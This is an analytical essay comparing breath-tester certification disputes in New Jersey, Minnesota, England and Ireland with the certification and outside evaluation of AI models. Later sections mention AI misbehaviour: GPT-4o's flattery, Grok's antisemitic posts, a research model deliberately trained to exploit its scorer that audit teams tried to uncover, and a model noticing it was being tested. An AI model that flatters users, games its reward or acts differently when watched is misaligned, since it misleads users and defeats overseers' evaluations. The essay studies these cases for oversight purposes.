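A plan that covers many properties needs more prompts for each one. With twenty independent tests of that size, an unchanged model would pass all of them only about once in ninety attempts (0.8²⁰). Around 1,900 prompts per test would raise its chance of passing all twenty to about 95 percent. Each version would then need about 38,000 answers judged, which is affordable if another model can do it but expensive if people have to.

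Approving changes in advance works best for a system with a defined job. For a model that screens benefit claims, a plan could allow the developer to adjust a filter within stated limits, revise the instructions and fine-tune on recent cases, as long as each new version still decided a set of past claims correctly. The plan would not cover a successor model or a new use. For a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, the certifier could approve a plan only for the properties it tests, such as refusing to help with weapons.

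Even a long list of tests can miss a fault that nobody anticipated, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A plan can limit the damage by requiring the developer to release each update to a small group first and to keep the previous version ready to restore. It can also require the developer to add a test for any new fault before the next update.

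## Known faults left unfixed

A change plan helps a developer who wants to update an approved system. But in New Jersey and Minnesota, people responsible for breath-testing instruments knew about faults in the firmware and left them in place for years.

### Six readings in space for four

The Alcotest should report the lowest acceptable reading from a driver's breaths. When a driver gives a third breath, the firmware has to compare six readings, one infrared and one fuel cell reading for each breath. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for New Jersey's firmware, had reserved memory for only four. The resulting buffer overflow corrupted the second fuel cell reading, though the firmware kept the third by storing it in an earlier location. If the second fuel cell reading was the lowest of the six, the instrument reported the next lowest instead.

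Suppose a driver's three breaths gave these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The first breath is too far from the other two to count. The second and third agree, so the correct result is 0.079, which becomes 0.07 when the instrument drops the third decimal. With the overflow, the instrument would use 0.081 and report 0.08, which is enough to convict.

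Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified the fault during the second hearing in 2007. Shaffer admitted the error was his and agreed it needed correcting. According to a footnote in the New Jersey Supreme Court's 2008 opinion, he said he had not corrected it because the case was pending.

His reason is understandable, because experts for both sides were examining version 3.11 and a correction would have changed it halfway through their work. But the police went on using the faulty version. The doubled tolerance had made third breaths rare, which hid most of the fault's effect.

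The second hearing also revealed that version 3.11 ran with a safety feature disabled. The original code could detect a catastrophic software error and shut the instrument down. A defence expert suggested that without this feature the Alcotest might print a wrong result, but he could not explain how. The experts otherwise agreed that the instrument would most likely get stuck in a loop and stop responding, which would be inconvenient but would not lead to a conviction. By the time the court ruled, Draeger had re-enabled the feature in other jurisdictions because of the New Jersey proceedings, but New Jersey's instruments still ran without it.

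### Worksheets in place of a correction

The special master proposed either rejecting every test with three breaths or recalculating the results with a formula Shaffer had devised. The justices chose recalculation because the printout showed all six readings correctly, and only the final result could be wrong.

They replaced Shaffer's doubled tolerance and turned the formula into a worksheet. The prosecutor checks whether the third breath agrees with the first, then with the second. If both pairs agree, the result is the lowest of the six readings. If only one pair agrees, the result is the lowest of that pair's four readings. If neither agrees, the test is invalid. The judge checks the arithmetic and puts it on the record.

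The worksheet is a good temporary fix, since anyone with the printout can repeat the calculation. It is less reliable than corrected firmware because somebody has to fill it in every time. A driver who pleads guilty early because of the printed result may do so before anyone has completed the worksheet.

### The version New Jersey never adopted

The 2008 order required the state to arrange the firmware corrections "forthwith". Draeger and the state produced a corrected version, 3.13, but the state later asked the court for permission to keep using 3.11. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2013), the state said that 3.13 would make its database of test results unusable. The 2008 order also required that database, so that defendants could examine results from instruments across the state. The state added that it was already looking for a replacement for the Alcotest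 7110, which Draeger had said would not be serviceable after 2016.

The defendants asked the justices to declare the instrument unfit for use without the corrections. The State Bar Association wanted a special master to investigate whether the state had complied. In September 2013 the court denied the defendants' motions and ruled that the state no longer had to make any of the firmware changes. It found that the state could not comply despite its best efforts, and that firmware version 3.11 was still reliable if prosecutors followed the rest of the 2008 order, including the worksheets. It also concluded that women over sixty needed further protection against refusal charges.

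The worksheets compensated for the overflow and the doubled tolerance, but not for the other missing corrections. The state no longer had to re-enable the shutdown feature or print the firmware version on each result.

The decision was defensible, because the database could reveal patterns that no single printout shows and the instrument seemed to have only about three years left. But the justices did not discuss whether the state could have kept a second database for results from 3.13, which seems the obvious alternative.

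### The emails in Minnesota

The fault in Minnesota was in the Intoxilyzer's 240 software, which required extra air from people who blew very hard. On 27 September 2006, a toxicologist at the state's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension emailed the manufacturer, CMI, that the instrument "on occasion" printed a result different from the one on its screen, and that blowing too hard raised the minimum sample from 1.1 to 4.1 litres. *Intoxilyzer breath test results under fire in Minnesota* (Americas Top DUI and DWI Attorneys, 2010) quotes a press report of the email.

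The 4.1-litre figure is doubtful, because Patrick Pulju, who maintained the instruments, later testified that the minimum breath volume rose to about 1.8 litres. Far more people can blow 1.8 litres than 4.1, and Jeffrey Sheridan, a defence lawyer, relied on the higher figure when he said that the fault would exclude about 80 percent of women.

The court record confirms that the fault persisted. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court, Pulju described it as an error in the current software when he testified at the December 2010 hearing, more than four years after the email.

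The reason for the delay is disputed. Charles Ramsay, the defence lawyer who later exposed the gas cylinder errors, alleged in *Minnesota DWI Lawyer Exposes "Smoking Gun" Proving Need for Software Review* (2008) that the bureau had left the instruments unrepaired on the advice of the attorney general's office. He wrote that the office feared a correction would encourage drivers who were demanding the source code, and wanted to wait until their challenge lost momentum. Ramsay cited one unnamed source at the bureau, and the post also advertised his services. He said elsewhere that CMI had supplied corrected software in April 2007 and that state officials had refused to install it.

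The state never conceded this, and the allegation appears to remain unconfirmed. When Ramsay's clients tried to join the state's lawsuit against CMI over the source code, the state quoted his talk of a "cover-up" as evidence of improper motives. Minnesota's *Plaintiff's Memorandum Opposing Applicants' Motion to Intervene*, filed in July 2008, did not answer the accusation, but a dispute about who could join a lawsuit hardly called for an answer. In the same filing, the state acknowledged that it routinely opposed releasing the source code to drivers, partly to "protect its litigation record". This makes Ramsay's account more plausible, but withholding code from opponents is not the same as knowingly leaving a fault in place.

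The federal judge let Ramsay's clients join the case. *Plaintiffs-Intervenors' Objection and Memorandum in Opposition to Proposed Consent Judgment* (Ramsay, Koewler and Gores, 2009) quotes the judge's reason: the state had opposed these drivers over the source code and could not represent them adequately. The judge made no finding about withheld corrections. At a hearing in January 2009, Ramsay repeated his claim that officials were refusing to fix the instrument, according to DUI Blog's *Breathalyzer Manufacturer Avoids Court Order* (2009).

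Minnesota's approval rules were probably not much of an obstacle to correcting the software, although they suggest a more innocent explanation for leaving it uncorrected. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety approved the 5000EN by listing its software versions, so it would have had to amend the list before police could use a corrected version. But it had already extended the list more than once, and for an earlier edition it had cited a state law that lets agencies skip the usual rule-making steps for good cause. The state also did not need the faulty software to prosecute drunk drivers. According to Ramsay and his colleagues, Aitkin and Carver counties had stopped using the Intoxilyzer by June 2009 and were still bringing cases.

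### Does strict approval discourage repair?

Critics of strict approval can build an argument on these cases:

1. Any change to an approved device opens it to a new review or a new challenge in court.
2. A review or challenge costs the operator time and money, and a correction also alerts past defendants that the earlier version was faulty.
3. Leaving a fault alone costs the operator little, because most of the harm falls on the people the device tests.
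4. Operators therefore put off corrections, and known faults persist.

Shaffer's testimony is direct evidence that the prospect of legal trouble can delay a correction. But he held back because of a pending case, not an approval rule. During the same period, Draeger re-enabled the shutdown feature in other jurisdictions, some of which presumably had approval rules of their own.

The argument assumes that faults do operators little harm, which is true only of some faults. New Jersey's operators could not review a driver's licence number on the Alcotest, and Draeger corrected this before version 3.11 went into service. A fault that lost convictions would probably get equally prompt attention. The argument therefore applies mostly to faults that harm drivers, and preventing those is one of the main purposes of approval.

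In American civil cases, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a person who falls on a broken staircase from using the owner's later repair to prove negligence. This gives owners one less reason to leave stairs broken, because the repair can't be used as an admission of fault. Extending the rule to drunk-driving cases would be unfair, because a driver may need a later correction to the breath-testing device to show that the original reading was wrong.

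Dropping the review of changes would remove the deterrent to fixing known faults, but New Jersey doubled its tolerance because nobody outside the state and Draeger had to approve the change. A better rule would treat repairs differently from redesigns, as the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes does for medical devices cleared under the 510(k) route. A manufacturer generally needs no new submission if the only purpose of a change is to return the device to its cleared specification. Under that test, Draeger could have corrected the overflow at once, since the Alcotest was always meant to report the lowest acceptable reading, but doubling the tolerance would have needed review.

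The weak point is deciding what the specification was. New Jersey could have called its doubled tolerance a repair, because Judge Orlando's opinion in *Foley* described the wider range. Someone independent of the operator should therefore check any claim that a change only restores the approved behaviour, even if the check happens after the correction is in use.

Correcting the software does not have to destroy evidence. Draeger could have kept an exact copy of version 3.11 for the experts while police used a corrected version. Printing the version number on every result would have shown which version produced it.

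### Urgent patches to AI models

The conflict is sharper for AI because a fault can affect millions of users within hours, while a full reassessment may take days or weeks. Two cases from 2025 show that a developer can sometimes avoid the choice.

When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI could go back to the previous version without a new assessment because it had already tested that version and knew how it behaved with users. The emergency change OpenAI made to the model's instructions the night before was riskier, since it had little time to test the flattering version with the new instructions.

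In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI stopped Grok's text replies there while it worked on the fault. xAI later explained that a change to the surrounding code had reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours. Turning off a service disrupts users but doesn't expose them to an untested version.

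In May of that year, somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. The July fault reached the instructions through the code instead.

Returning to an earlier version doesn't help if every earlier version has the same fault, and turning off the service isn't practical if too many people depend on it. A newly discovered trick for getting past a model's safeguards often works on older versions too. The developer then has to change the system quickly. Adding a filter is usually faster than retraining the model, and a filter is easier to reassess because it doesn't change the weights. The main new risk is that it blocks harmless requests. Further training should wait for the full set of tests.

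Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it under Article 20. But an unplanned correction may itself be a substantial modification and so need a new assessment, since the Act's definition does not exempt changes that restore compliance. The Act has no general exception for urgent repairs, although for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, national authorities can allow a system into use before its assessment is complete.

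This conflict is mild for a company that assesses its own recruitment software, because the company can repeat the assessment as fast as it can run the tests. The maker of an AI medical device that needs an outside assessor may have to disable the device while waiting for the assessment.

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider to investigate a serious incident and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. It does not need their permission, so an open inquiry would be a weak reason for leaving a fault in place.

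American state laws are less of an obstacle to quick patches, because a substantial modification requires a new report, not a new approval. California's law has no separate exception for emergencies, so a developer in a hurry has some reason to decide that its patch is not substantial.

Like New Jersey's worksheets, a filter added in an emergency corrects the output but leaves the underlying fault in place. The court intended the worksheets to last only until Draeger revised the firmware, but five years later it accepted them in place of the revision. A certifier that accepts an emergency filter should therefore set a deadline for the developer to either repair the model or show that the filter is enough.

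## Who may examine the software, and who pays

Reading the source code exposed fewer faults than drivers' lawyers had hoped. Draeger itself revealed the Alcotest's third-breath error, but only after a court had sent the case back so that outsiders could inspect the code. Staff at Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension had suspected for years that the Intoxilyzer rejected valid breath samples. Drivers elsewhere fought for the same access to the code and usually had to pay for it themselves.

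### The fight over Minnesota's code

Minnesota prosecutors could introduce a reading from an approved instrument without calling an expert to vouch for it, so a driver who doubted the reading had to find evidence against it. CMI, which made the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, kept the source code secret. In 2006 Dale Underdahl, who was contesting the loss of his licence, asked for all of the code, and a trial judge ordered the state to produce it. The state tried to block the order. According to *Intoxilyzers*, an account by Lori Swanson, the attorney general at the time, the state argued that it did not possess the code and that federal copyright law barred it from handing over the manufacturer's work. In 2007 the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to block the order.

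The Minnesota Supreme Court later wrote that the state then gave Underdahl the code. The state probably did so later than the court's wording implies, because in May 2009 it was still saying that it did not have the code, according to the Star Tribune's *Legal basis of breath test challenged* (2009).

The 2007 ruling had not settled what a driver must show to get the code. The court addressed that question in *State v. Underdahl* (2009), which combined criminal cases against Underdahl and Timothy Brunner. It accepted that the state controlled the code, because the state's request for bids had claimed ownership of copyrighted material. But it also required a driver to make a plausible showing that the code would help the defence. Underdahl argued only that attacking the testing method was the one way to challenge a reading, and he lost. Brunner won after submitting nine exhibits, including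 a computer scientist's 13-page statement about faults in voting machines and a summary of the defence report on New Jersey's Alcotest.

None of Brunner's exhibits was evidence of a fault in the Intoxilyzer. The New Jersey report concerned another company's instrument, so it could show only that a breath tester's code may contain errors. Another driver, Jeffrey Miller, had something closer to direct evidence. His lawyer told the trial judge that the instrument had read its control sample too high during Miller's test, and that a software developer was ready to look for the cause in the code. In the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota vs. Jeffrey Allan Miller* (2009), two of the three judges called this speculation and upheld the trial judge's refusal. Miller had filed no documents, and his lawyer had not explained how the developer would use the code.

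Judge Ross dissented on this point. He asked how anyone could explain in detail what a secret code would prove while it was still secret. The objection seems logically right to me, but a low threshold also has a drawback, because every driver can meet it.

 After 2007, requests for the code became routine, and judges in at least 69 counties granted them in more than 4,200 cases.

### A bound book and a trip to Kentucky

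Judges granted the requests, but CMI still held the code. Minnesota sued the company in federal court in March 2008 for breach of contract and copyright infringement. According to Leagle, the trial judges in the Underdahl and Brunner cases had given the state 30 days to produce the code or face dismissal of some charges.

Minnesota and CMI proposed a settlement under which drivers' experts could read the code at CMI's headquarters in Owensboro, Kentucky. They would get a bound paper copy with "Do Not Copy" on each page, and a redacted electronic version. Judge Donovan Frank of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to approve the settlement in February 2009, in *State of Minnesota v. CMI of Kentucky, Inc*. He objected to making drivers travel to Kentucky when some were poor enough to qualify for a public defender. He also mentioned a simpler arrangement, in which the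 state, CMI and the defence lawyers would agree on one or more experts to examine the code under a confidentiality order that state courts could adopt.

The two sides reached a second settlement on 29 May 2009, according to the court docket on Justia. A driver could get the printed code in Minnesota for $250, but the complete electronic version stayed in Owensboro, where experts could examine it from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. CMI also agreed to pay the state $50,000 for experts to analyse and defend the code.

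The drivers who had joined the case also opposed this. In *Plaintiffs-Intervenors' Objection and Memorandum in Opposition to Proposed Consent Judgment*, their lawyers compared giving experts a paper copy of the code to giving a forensic laboratory a photograph of a gun. They argued that an expert needs to search the code and run programs on it, some of which take longer than an eight-hour day. CMI offered only the current version, although earlier ones might reveal faults introduced by an update. The company's staff could also watch the experts and tell the state what they saw. The lawyers pointed out that in New Jersey each side's experts had examined the Alcotest's code in their own laboratories.

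The Minnesota County Attorneys Association had already supported the settlement in its own brief, arguing that an expert's fee was much higher than the cost of a trip to Kentucky, and that drivers needed only one analysis because the code was the same in every case. It also warned that most, and probably all, police agencies had stopped using the Intoxilyzer. Blood and urine tests took longer to produce a result, which delayed the suspension of drunk drivers' licences.

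The association was right about sharing the cost. The $50,000 that CMI promised the state comes to about $12 for each of the 4,200 cases, and even an analysis several times as expensive would have been cheap if every driver had contributed. But the drivers' lawyers were right about the conditions. The code ran to 1,113 printed pages, and Timothy Black, one of their experts, spent six and a half hours with it in Kentucky in August 2009. Reading it all in that time would have allowed about 21 seconds a page. He sensibly concentrated on the parts he expected to be faulty, but that is a poor basis for judging the rest.

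### What the Minnesota reviewers found

In January 2010 the state's Supreme Court assigned the disputes over the code to one judge, Jerome Abrams, who heard the experts that December. The drivers had hired Computer Forensic Services, and Karl Schubert, a member of its team, had gone through the code line by line. In its report, the firm concluded that the instruments gave valid measurements and worked as designed. Schubert then split from the firm in the case and testified for the drivers, while the state called the firm's vice president. Abrams wrote that the firm's report cast "a large shadow over the hearing".

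The drivers' experts were still concerned that mobile phones could interfere with the instrument. Black said that it could detect radio interference only in a band around 150 megahertz, while mobile phones operated at about 900. Mary Catherine McMurray, who had once certified Wisconsin's instruments, said that phones had produced positive readings from sober people, but had no documented results. The state's expert, Stephen Nuspl, answered that a phone would have to be remarkably close to the instrument, and that operators could keep phones out of the room.

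Schubert's main complaint was that the instrument printed no margin of error. He put the margin at 10 percent for a reading of 0.08, so the true level could lie anywhere from 0.072 to 0.088. The state's original specification had allowed an error of only 3 percent or 0.003, whichever was larger. Abrams found that the two margins weren't comparable, because the specification concerned reference samples and the study Schubert relied on concerned people, whose breath varies more. That answers the claim that CMI broke the specification, but the variation in people's breath still matters for a driver with a reading of 0.081.

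The only defect that changed a ruling was a fault in the 240 software, which rejected some hard breaths. State staff had been writing to CMI about it since 2006, so the drivers did not need the code to discover it. But the proceedings put those staff under oath, and the ruling that followed limited how prosecutors could use the instrument's reports of a failed breath.

In 2012 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld Abrams. It held for the first time that a judge deciding whether to admit evidence need only find that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. Since Abrams had found the numerical readings reliable, drivers could not repeat the rejected criticisms of the code at their own trials, but they could still challenge the control sample or the officer's procedure. The court said that its approval was not "fixed in amber" and that judges could consider newly discovered evidence or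 a substantial new analysis.

Three justices dissented in part. Justice Alan Page, who had written the 2007 ruling, accepted that the readings were generally admissible but thought the code could still matter in a particular trial. A driver might ask whether the officer had kept phones away from the instrument, he wrote, but the question would mean little if nobody could explain why phones mattered. A driver accused of refusing the test would have only their own word against the officer's. Justice Helen Meyer, who had written the 2009 ruling, joined him. Their earlier rulings had opened the code to examination, and both thought the court was now making it useless.

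The majority replied that experts could still testify about interference from phones, and about the 240 fault if the driver disputed the officer's account. The dissent seems to have read the ruling too broadly on those two examples. Page makes a stronger general point, that a defect may be too rare to make thousands of readings inadmissible and still give a jury reason to doubt one of them. Swanson, however, feared that jurors confused by a "science trial" would acquit thousands of drivers.

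### Black-box tests and code review in New Jersey

The New Jersey Supreme Court saw considerable merit in the argument that how an instrument works may not matter if black-box tests show that it repeatedly measures known samples correctly. The justices allowed a code review anyway, because the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake and Draeger had finally agreed to take part.

The review had mixed results. A defence expert counted thousands of programming errors, most of which the state and Draeger described as matters of style. Draeger's own expert found the third-breath error. Neither of the two firms that examined the code noticed that it corrected for ageing fuel cells, a feature that altered drivers' readings. Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, disclosed it. The court nevertheless said it was confident that the exhaustive record had revealed the code's errors, which is hard to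 accept after both firms had missed this correction.

But the features that emerged show why tests on known samples were not enough either. One of them concerned how the Alcotest turned a stream of infrared readings into a single result. It averaged the first two, averaged that figure with the third, and so on, so the last reading counted for half the result, the one before it for a quarter, and earlier ones for progressively less. Suppose the readings during a breath were 0.066, 0.076, 0.082 and 0.084:

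(0.066 + 0.076) / 2 = 0.071

(0.071 + 0.082) / 2 = 0.0765

(0.0765 + 0.084) / 2 = 0.08025

With the third decimal dropped, an ordinary average of 0.077 becomes 0.07, while the Alcotest's method gives 0.08. The court approved the Alcotest's method because the last air out of the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood, and in practice the readings have nearly levelled off before the instrument accepts a breath. But a test on a known sample cannot distinguish the two methods, because the vapour has the same concentration throughout and any average gives the same result.

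The third-breath error was also very hard to detect without reading the code. The court estimated that about 5 percent of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. If the second fuel cell reading is the lowest of the six about one time in six, and skipping it changes the second decimal about one time in five, the error alters the printed result in roughly one test in 600 (0.05 × 1/6 × 1/5). The last two fractions are guesses, but if they are close, a laboratory would probably have to simulate thousands of complete tests to notice the error by chance, while a tester who had read the code could trigger it deliberately in an afternoon.

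Code review and black-box testing therefore work best together, since testers can use the code to decide where to look. In New Jersey, though, the most productive part was the hearing, where the people who had written and studied the firmware had to answer questions about it.

The court also ordered some cheaper kinds of access. The state had to give every defendant twelve documents on the instrument's calibration and accuracy, along with access to its database of test results. The special master also wanted the state to train defence lawyers and their experts, but the justices gave that job to Draeger, which could charge a reasonable fee.

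### England's two questions and Ireland's inspections

English drivers have mostly asked for records such as an instrument's logs, calibration certificates and stored results, rather than its source code. In 2017 the High Court overturned an order for such records in a case from Manchester, and Sir Brian Leveson gave guidance that is quoted in the High Court of Justice's *DPP v Walsall Magistrates' Court & Anor* (2019). A driver's expert must first show how the device could read far too high while printing a report that it was working properly, and how the requested records could help to prove that this had happened.

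The 2019 case concerned two men whose lower readings were 55 and 45 against the limit of 35. Both said they had drunk too little to be over it. Their defence statements listed the same nine criticisms of the Lion Intoxilyser, with the same misspellings. One of the men, Ramachandra Bhusal, offered no expert evidence for them. The certificate for his instrument's control gas had expired, and the district judge thought this justified releasing a year of stored results. The High Court disagreed because nobody had explained how the expiry could affect the reading.

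Neill Thaiss did have an expert report, which suggested that normal variation could reduce his reading of 45 to 39. The judges could not follow the calculation, and it looks wrong, because the report gave the variation as 3.75 percent, or less than 2 micrograms. Even 39 was above the legal limit, although English prosecutors do not normally charge drivers below 40.

The prosecution argued that the stored results would not help determine an instrument's variation because they come from people who had drunk different amounts. This is a good reason to refuse access to other drivers' readings, but a much weaker one to refuse the control tests stored with them, which could show drift over several months.

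The court's main argument was that the Intoxilyser checks itself before, between and after the two breaths, so a faulty instrument will fail to work instead of giving a false reading. That is plausible for a failing sensor, but the Alcotest passed its control tests while its firmware could misreport a third breath, so a clean printout does not rule out a software fault. Leveson's first question is the one Judge Ross thought unfair in Minnesota, since a driver may need the records to answer it. The English judges asked it anyway because, without some such test, anyone who claimed to have drunk only two cans of lager could demand a year of records. The copied defence statements suggest that many would. A driver can still give evidence about how little he drank without having to explain how the device went wrong.

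Irish judges have been more willing to let drivers examine the software. In March 2025 Judge Catherine Staines ruled that defendants may apply for a full inspection of the hardware and software of the Evidenser, the breath-testing instrument in Irish police stations. The Director of Public Prosecutions challenged the ruling, and in August 2026 the High Court found no error in it, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026). An application can still fail, and an inspection is of little use to a driver who cannot afford an expert.

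### The case that nobody would pay for

New Jersey's attempt to test the Alcotest 9510 failed for that reason. In January 2023 the state asked its Supreme Court to take nine drunk-driving cases and settle whether the new model was reliable. The court took one, Colleen Cunningham's, and appointed Judge Richard Geiger to hear the evidence.

Cunningham asked the state to pay for her experts. She argued that the state had wanted a ruling for everybody, and that she was the named defendant only "by mere happenstance". The state had paid for the defence experts in the case about the missing thermometer checks. Geiger agreed with Cunningham in August 2023.

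The state objected that, unlike in this case, the defendant in the thermometer case, Eileen Cassidy, had been poor and a police officer had allegedly falsified records. It also argued that it would have a conflict of interest if it had to approve the experts hired to oppose it, and that Cunningham would have had to pay for her own experts in any ordinary case. In October 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled Geiger's order but let Cunningham apply to the Office of the Public Defender, which found that she did not qualify. She tried again in 2024. In July 2025 the justices again refused to make the state pay for experts but ordered it to pay for daily transcripts. In August they declined to reconsider.

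Cunningham then withdrew her challenge. According to the order published by the New Jersey Courts, some of the lawyers suggested going on without a named defendant, having the court hire the experts, or bringing back other defendants. The justices thought all three options were unworkable and would cause more delay. None of the other eight drivers had asked to take Cunningham's place. On 19 December 2025 the court dismissed the case and lifted its pause on other prosecutions that relied on the instrument. Drivers may still challenge the 9510 individually, at their own expense.

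The state's objection about the conflict of interest has some merit, but governments already pay for public defenders without choosing their experts. A separate fund with its own administrator could have kept the state from choosing the experts here. The argument that Cunningham would have paid anyway is weaker. In an ordinary case she might have pleaded guilty or contested only her own test, and she had no reason to finance a study of an instrument used across the state. The study would have mostly benefited other drivers and the prosecutors, who wanted a ruling they could cite. Nearly three years after the state asked for that ruling, New Jersey was convicting drivers on an instrument whose reliability its highest court had not ruled on.

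### What an examiner would read in an AI model

An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. Programmers write firmware as instructions, so a reader can find the line that reserves space for four readings and see that it should be six. Training produces a model's weights, and no person chooses them individually. Meta's Llama-2-7b, a small model by current standards, has about seven billion weights. Printed at 500 to a page, they would fill about 14 million pages, compared with Minnesota's 1,113. An expert who read them all would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

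Several other things do some of the work of source code:

| Material | What an examiner could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and the rules for rewarding answers | What the developer was trying to produce | Harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's refusals |
| Weights that the examiner can run and modify | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and which internal patterns accompany bad behaviour | Researchers can interpret only part of what they find |
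| Instructions and filters | What the system should refuse | The model may not follow the instructions |
| The developer's test results and internal messages | Which faults the developer already knew about | The developer chooses what to record |

The instructions and filters are most like Draeger's code, because people wrote them and an examiner can read them directly. Internal messages may be the most revealing. Minnesota's emails with CMI were better evidence of the 240 fault than any reading of the code. Expert testers at OpenAI had noticed something odd about GPT-4o before the company released the update that made it flatter users.

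Some experimental evidence suggests that examiners do better with access to the inside of a model. In March 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which it had deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams tried to find the objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams and one artificial model are a small sample, but the result is consistent with New Jersey's experience, since knowing how a system was built helps an examiner decide which questions to ask.

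The dispute over on-site inspection at Owensboro is also likely to recur with AI. Draeger and CMI were protecting trade secrets, and an AI developer has a further reason to keep its weights on its own premises, because anyone who copies them can cheaply remove the safeguards. On-site inspection is therefore easier to defend for AI than it was for breath testers, but the drivers' objections to the terms still apply. Examiners need their own tools, enough uninterrupted time, earlier versions for comparison, and some assurance that the company is not watching everything they try.

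### Access for outside evaluators

So far, outside evaluators have examined leading AI models mostly by agreement with the developers. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release. METR could see the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. This access allowed a much better examination than only putting questions to the model. In return, however, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, which gave the company a veto over the findings.

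Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards that year. It received versions of the models that did not refuse dangerous requests, and it could switch off some protections to test the others separately. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models that summer, with some safeguards relaxed.

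Extra access does not always lead to a finding. In January 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a few days of access to early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not think its results were good evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use and gave no formal assessment. Cunningham would not have faced this problem even with ample money for experts, because a breath tester cannot tell a simulator from a driver and act differently.

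Funding is also different here. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. The evaluators can therefore afford the work, but they depend on the developer's consent, as New Jersey's special master did while Draeger refused to take part. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is meant to change this. Companies that sign it promise independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and the promise applies only to models that carry systemic risk.

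Illinois will go further from 2028, when it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor will mainly check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. This is closer to Britain's factory accreditation than to a test of the instrument, and a company with a weak framework could pass. The developer will presumably hire and pay the auditor, as companies do for their accounts. This solves Cunningham's problem, because the person with the least to spend no longer has to pay, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator choose the auditor and bill the developer would reduce that pressure.

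### Machine-generated evidence in federal courts

U.S. federal courts may soon have a rule about who must prove that an AI system's output is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sound methods. A party that submits a machine's output without an expert can avoid that test. The proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard as an expert's testimony. If a company introduced an AI system's estimate of its losses, for example, the company would have to show that the system was reliable for that purpose.

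The proposal exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as a digital thermometer. It isn't obvious whether a breath tester would count as one. The device does a single job, but New Jersey needed two hearings and two software firms to establish how the Alcotest worked.

Rule 707 would put the initial cost on the party relying on the machine, whereas the English presumption puts it on the driver. It would not by itself entitle the other side to see the weights, the training data or the developer's tests, so disputes like Underdahl's would continue. It would also leave state courts, which hear nearly all drunk-driving cases, to make their own rules, although many states copy the federal ones. The federal judiciary accepted public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Under the usual procedure, which ends with the Supreme Court and Congress, the rule could not take effect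 before December 2027.

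## Where the comparison between breath testers and AI models holds and fails

Breath testers are a guide to AI certification only if the two are alike in the respects that caused the trouble. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An authority approves a type, described on paper, and relies on the approval for every copy.
2. The approved system changes afterwards.
3. The people who run it and keep its records have an interest in the results.
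4. Under these conditions, important changes can go unexamined for years unless somebody outside has the right to check them.
5. An AI certificate will therefore become unreliable unless somebody outside can check the changes.

Premises 2 and 3 fit AI at least as well as they fit breath testers. The argument is weaker at premise 4, where the evidence comes from lawsuits, and at step 5, which assumes that an outsider would know how to check.

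### Approval, change and interest

Premise 1 already holds for AI medical devices, because the FDA authorises a device and hospitals rely on that authorisation for every copy. No government has a settled scheme like this for general-purpose models. The closest equivalent in the United States is informal. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models in August 2026, using criteria it had not specified. Such permission doesn't describe what was approved, so neither the developer nor a court could tell whether it covers next month's update. If governments do start issuing certificates, they will almost have to certify types, since nobody can assess every conversation in advance.

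Change after approval is a bigger problem for AI. New Jersey's police kept one version of the Alcotest's firmware for more than eight years, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. Customers also fine-tune AI models, whereas police forces could not alter the Alcotest's firmware.

Frequent updates make outside checking laborious. Twenty margin tests of the size worked out earlier take about 38,000 judged answers for each version. A developer that updated one model every week would need nearly two million a year, not counting tests of customers' variants.

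AI developers also have a strong stake in the results of their evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the company itself or by vendors it selected. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because METR and Britain's AI Security Institute also evaluate models, though both depend on the developers' cooperation.

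A company that runs its own AI model also does nearly all the jobs that were divided among several organizations in New Jersey. There, Draeger wrote the firmware, a state laboratory tested it, the State Police calibrated the instruments and prosecutors used the results. This division sometimes let one of them expose another, as when prosecutors indicted the sergeant who allegedly skipped the thermometer check.

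A developer's interests conflict less directly with its customers' than the state's did with the driver's. It usually loses business when its model gets worse, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users complaining. But the threat of losing business works badly when customers like the fault, or when the person harmed is not a customer. Someone injured by an attacker who got instructions from a chatbot may never learn that a model was involved.

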